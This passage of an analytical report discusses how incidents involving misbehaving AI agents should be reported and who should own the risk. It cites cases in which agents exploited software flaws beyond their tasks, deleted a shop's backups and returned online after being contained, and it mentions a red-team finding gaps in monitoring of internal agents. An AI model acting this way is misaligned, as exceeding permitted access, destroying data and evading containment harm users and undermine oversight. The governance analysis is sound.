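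OpenAI rewards jailbreaks based on the harm they might lead to. Its safety bounty excludes those that only make a model rude or get it to reveal what anyone could find with a search engine, but a separate private programme pays $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak that defeats the company's biosafety challenge. This approach is closer to the sceptics' view of jailbreaks than to Qi and colleagues' argument that any broken refusal is a security failure.

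The usual labels for software flaws don't fit an agent's behaviour either. One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in the package store has a CVE number, which lets other companies check whether they run the faulty software. The agents' readiness to exploit it would be hard to number in the same way, because there is no faulty line of code to identify and no one could be certain that a later version had fixed the problem. There is also no product to list, since OpenAI never released the research model.

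Severity scores are also hard to assign when there was no attacker. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to decide what to repair first. The score depends partly on the damage and partly on the attacker, including what access the attacker needs and whether the attack works over a network, so the assessor has to imagine an attacker. The deleted backups could be scored as a serious loss of integrity and availability, with no loss of confidentiality. For that damage, version 3.1 of the formula gives 6.0 out of 10 if the assessor imagines someone working at the machine itself with an administrator's rights, and 8.1 if the assessor imagines someone with an ordinary login working over the network. Neither score reflects how often the model does such things.

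### Separate reports for safety and security

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI website that gives only its authors' views, argues that the framework doesn't meet the needs of security staff, who have to know how an attacker could exploit a flaw, how many people already know about it and which other products share the faulty part. Publishing a warning does little harm if attackers already know about the flaw, but if few people do, it may be better to wait until there is a patch.

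These questions make little sense for many other incidents. In one of the post's examples, a traffic camera misread the writing on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an innocent driver got a fine. There was no attack to describe. The post therefore proposes either extra fields for security incidents or a parallel process for them, with a clear route for turning a safety report into a security report.

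Such a route is necessary because the same flaw can both harm people and help attackers. The post describes a hypothetical recognition system that fails to see people with certain facial features as human. This may harm those people, and a burglar could exploit it to get past a security camera.

In the agent cases of 2025 and 2026, information needed to go the other way, from security teams to people who study training. Alibaba's team and Hugging Face each began with what looked like a security incident, but the cause turned out to be agents doing things their tasks did not call for. If security teams have no way to get such reports to people who study training, the response will probably end once someone changes the passwords.

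### Who could own these risks

Developers are best placed to take responsibility for a model's behaviour, because only they can change its training and compare incidents across customers. OpenAI now plans to set levels of misbehaviour at which it will intervene in a training run, and to run alignment tests on models that it uses only internally. But a developer can't know which of a customer's files are irreplaceable, and it may struggle to monitor even its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, October 2026) found gaps in how OpenAI had been monitoring the agents it uses internally. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026), but METR hasn't checked this.

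The companies that deploy agents already bear much of the loss when an agent causes harm, and they decide which systems and data an agent can access. They also decide what agents can see of one another's work, which mattered a great deal in Vaid's experiments. But they can't retrain a model that another company provides, and many have no one who could tell whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or has a lasting tendency to misbehave.

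A joint role would combine the two groups' knowledge. OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and it is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident plan. The procedure will specify which teams must take part and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify victims or approve a restart. For the most serious alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, the default would have been to stop the test.

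Who has the power to pause and restart an agent matters more than which teams share responsibility for it. When several teams share a duty, each may wait for another to act, and on 27 June nobody decided to stop. A joint role also requires both security and alignment staff, which OpenAI has but a furniture shop doesn't.

Regulators could assign the duty by law, for instance by requiring developers to investigate customers' reports of misbehaving agents and to warn other customers. Regulators would find it much harder to investigate the reports themselves, since Wijk and colleagues needed more than a thousand transcripts and the help of OpenAI's staff to reach preliminary answers. Existing rules also tend to cover cases with a faulty product or a culprit. Europe's 24-hour reporting rule covers vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, so it would not apply to the deleted backups. The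 police who received Hugging Face's report would normally look for a person who meant to break in.

### Whether existing practice already covers these cases

Many security specialists would say that these risks need no new owner. Most large companies already use change control, which requires someone to approve a risky change before anyone makes it. Insider-risk programmes limit what trusted staff can reach and watch for misuse, whether or not it is malicious. Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reports that security experts drew similar lessons from Anthropic's incidents. The profession has also taken up the subject quickly. Within six days of OpenAI disclosing its part in the intrusion, heads of security had produced the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds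 of their colleagues reviewed.

They are right about much of the damage. Requiring a second person to approve any deletion of backups is a rule far older than language models, and it would have saved the shop's orders. A gateway that refers an agent's deletions to a person applies the same rule. OpenAI also concluded that limited access, isolation and strong authentication are as important as ever, as long as no single safeguard is relied on alone.

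OpenAI's staff took this approach in early July when they withdrew the agents' credentials, closed the known flaws and informed the software's maker, but agents were back on the internet within three days. Stricter isolation might have held. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

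Insider-risk practice assumes that removing the insider removes the problem, but other agents running on the same model may share the tendency that caused it. Change control works only if somebody reads each request, and an agent may make hundreds a day.

The most workable division is to make the deploying company responsible for the damage an agent does and the developer responsible for the agent's behaviour. The deploying company needs little more than existing security practice to do its part. The developer's part depends on it hearing about the behaviour and having to respond, and a customer can arrange some of that by contract without waiting for a regulator. The furniture shop could ask the developer to agree to accept the shop's logs, tell it within a week whether other customers have had the same trouble, and name the person who will decide what to change in the model.
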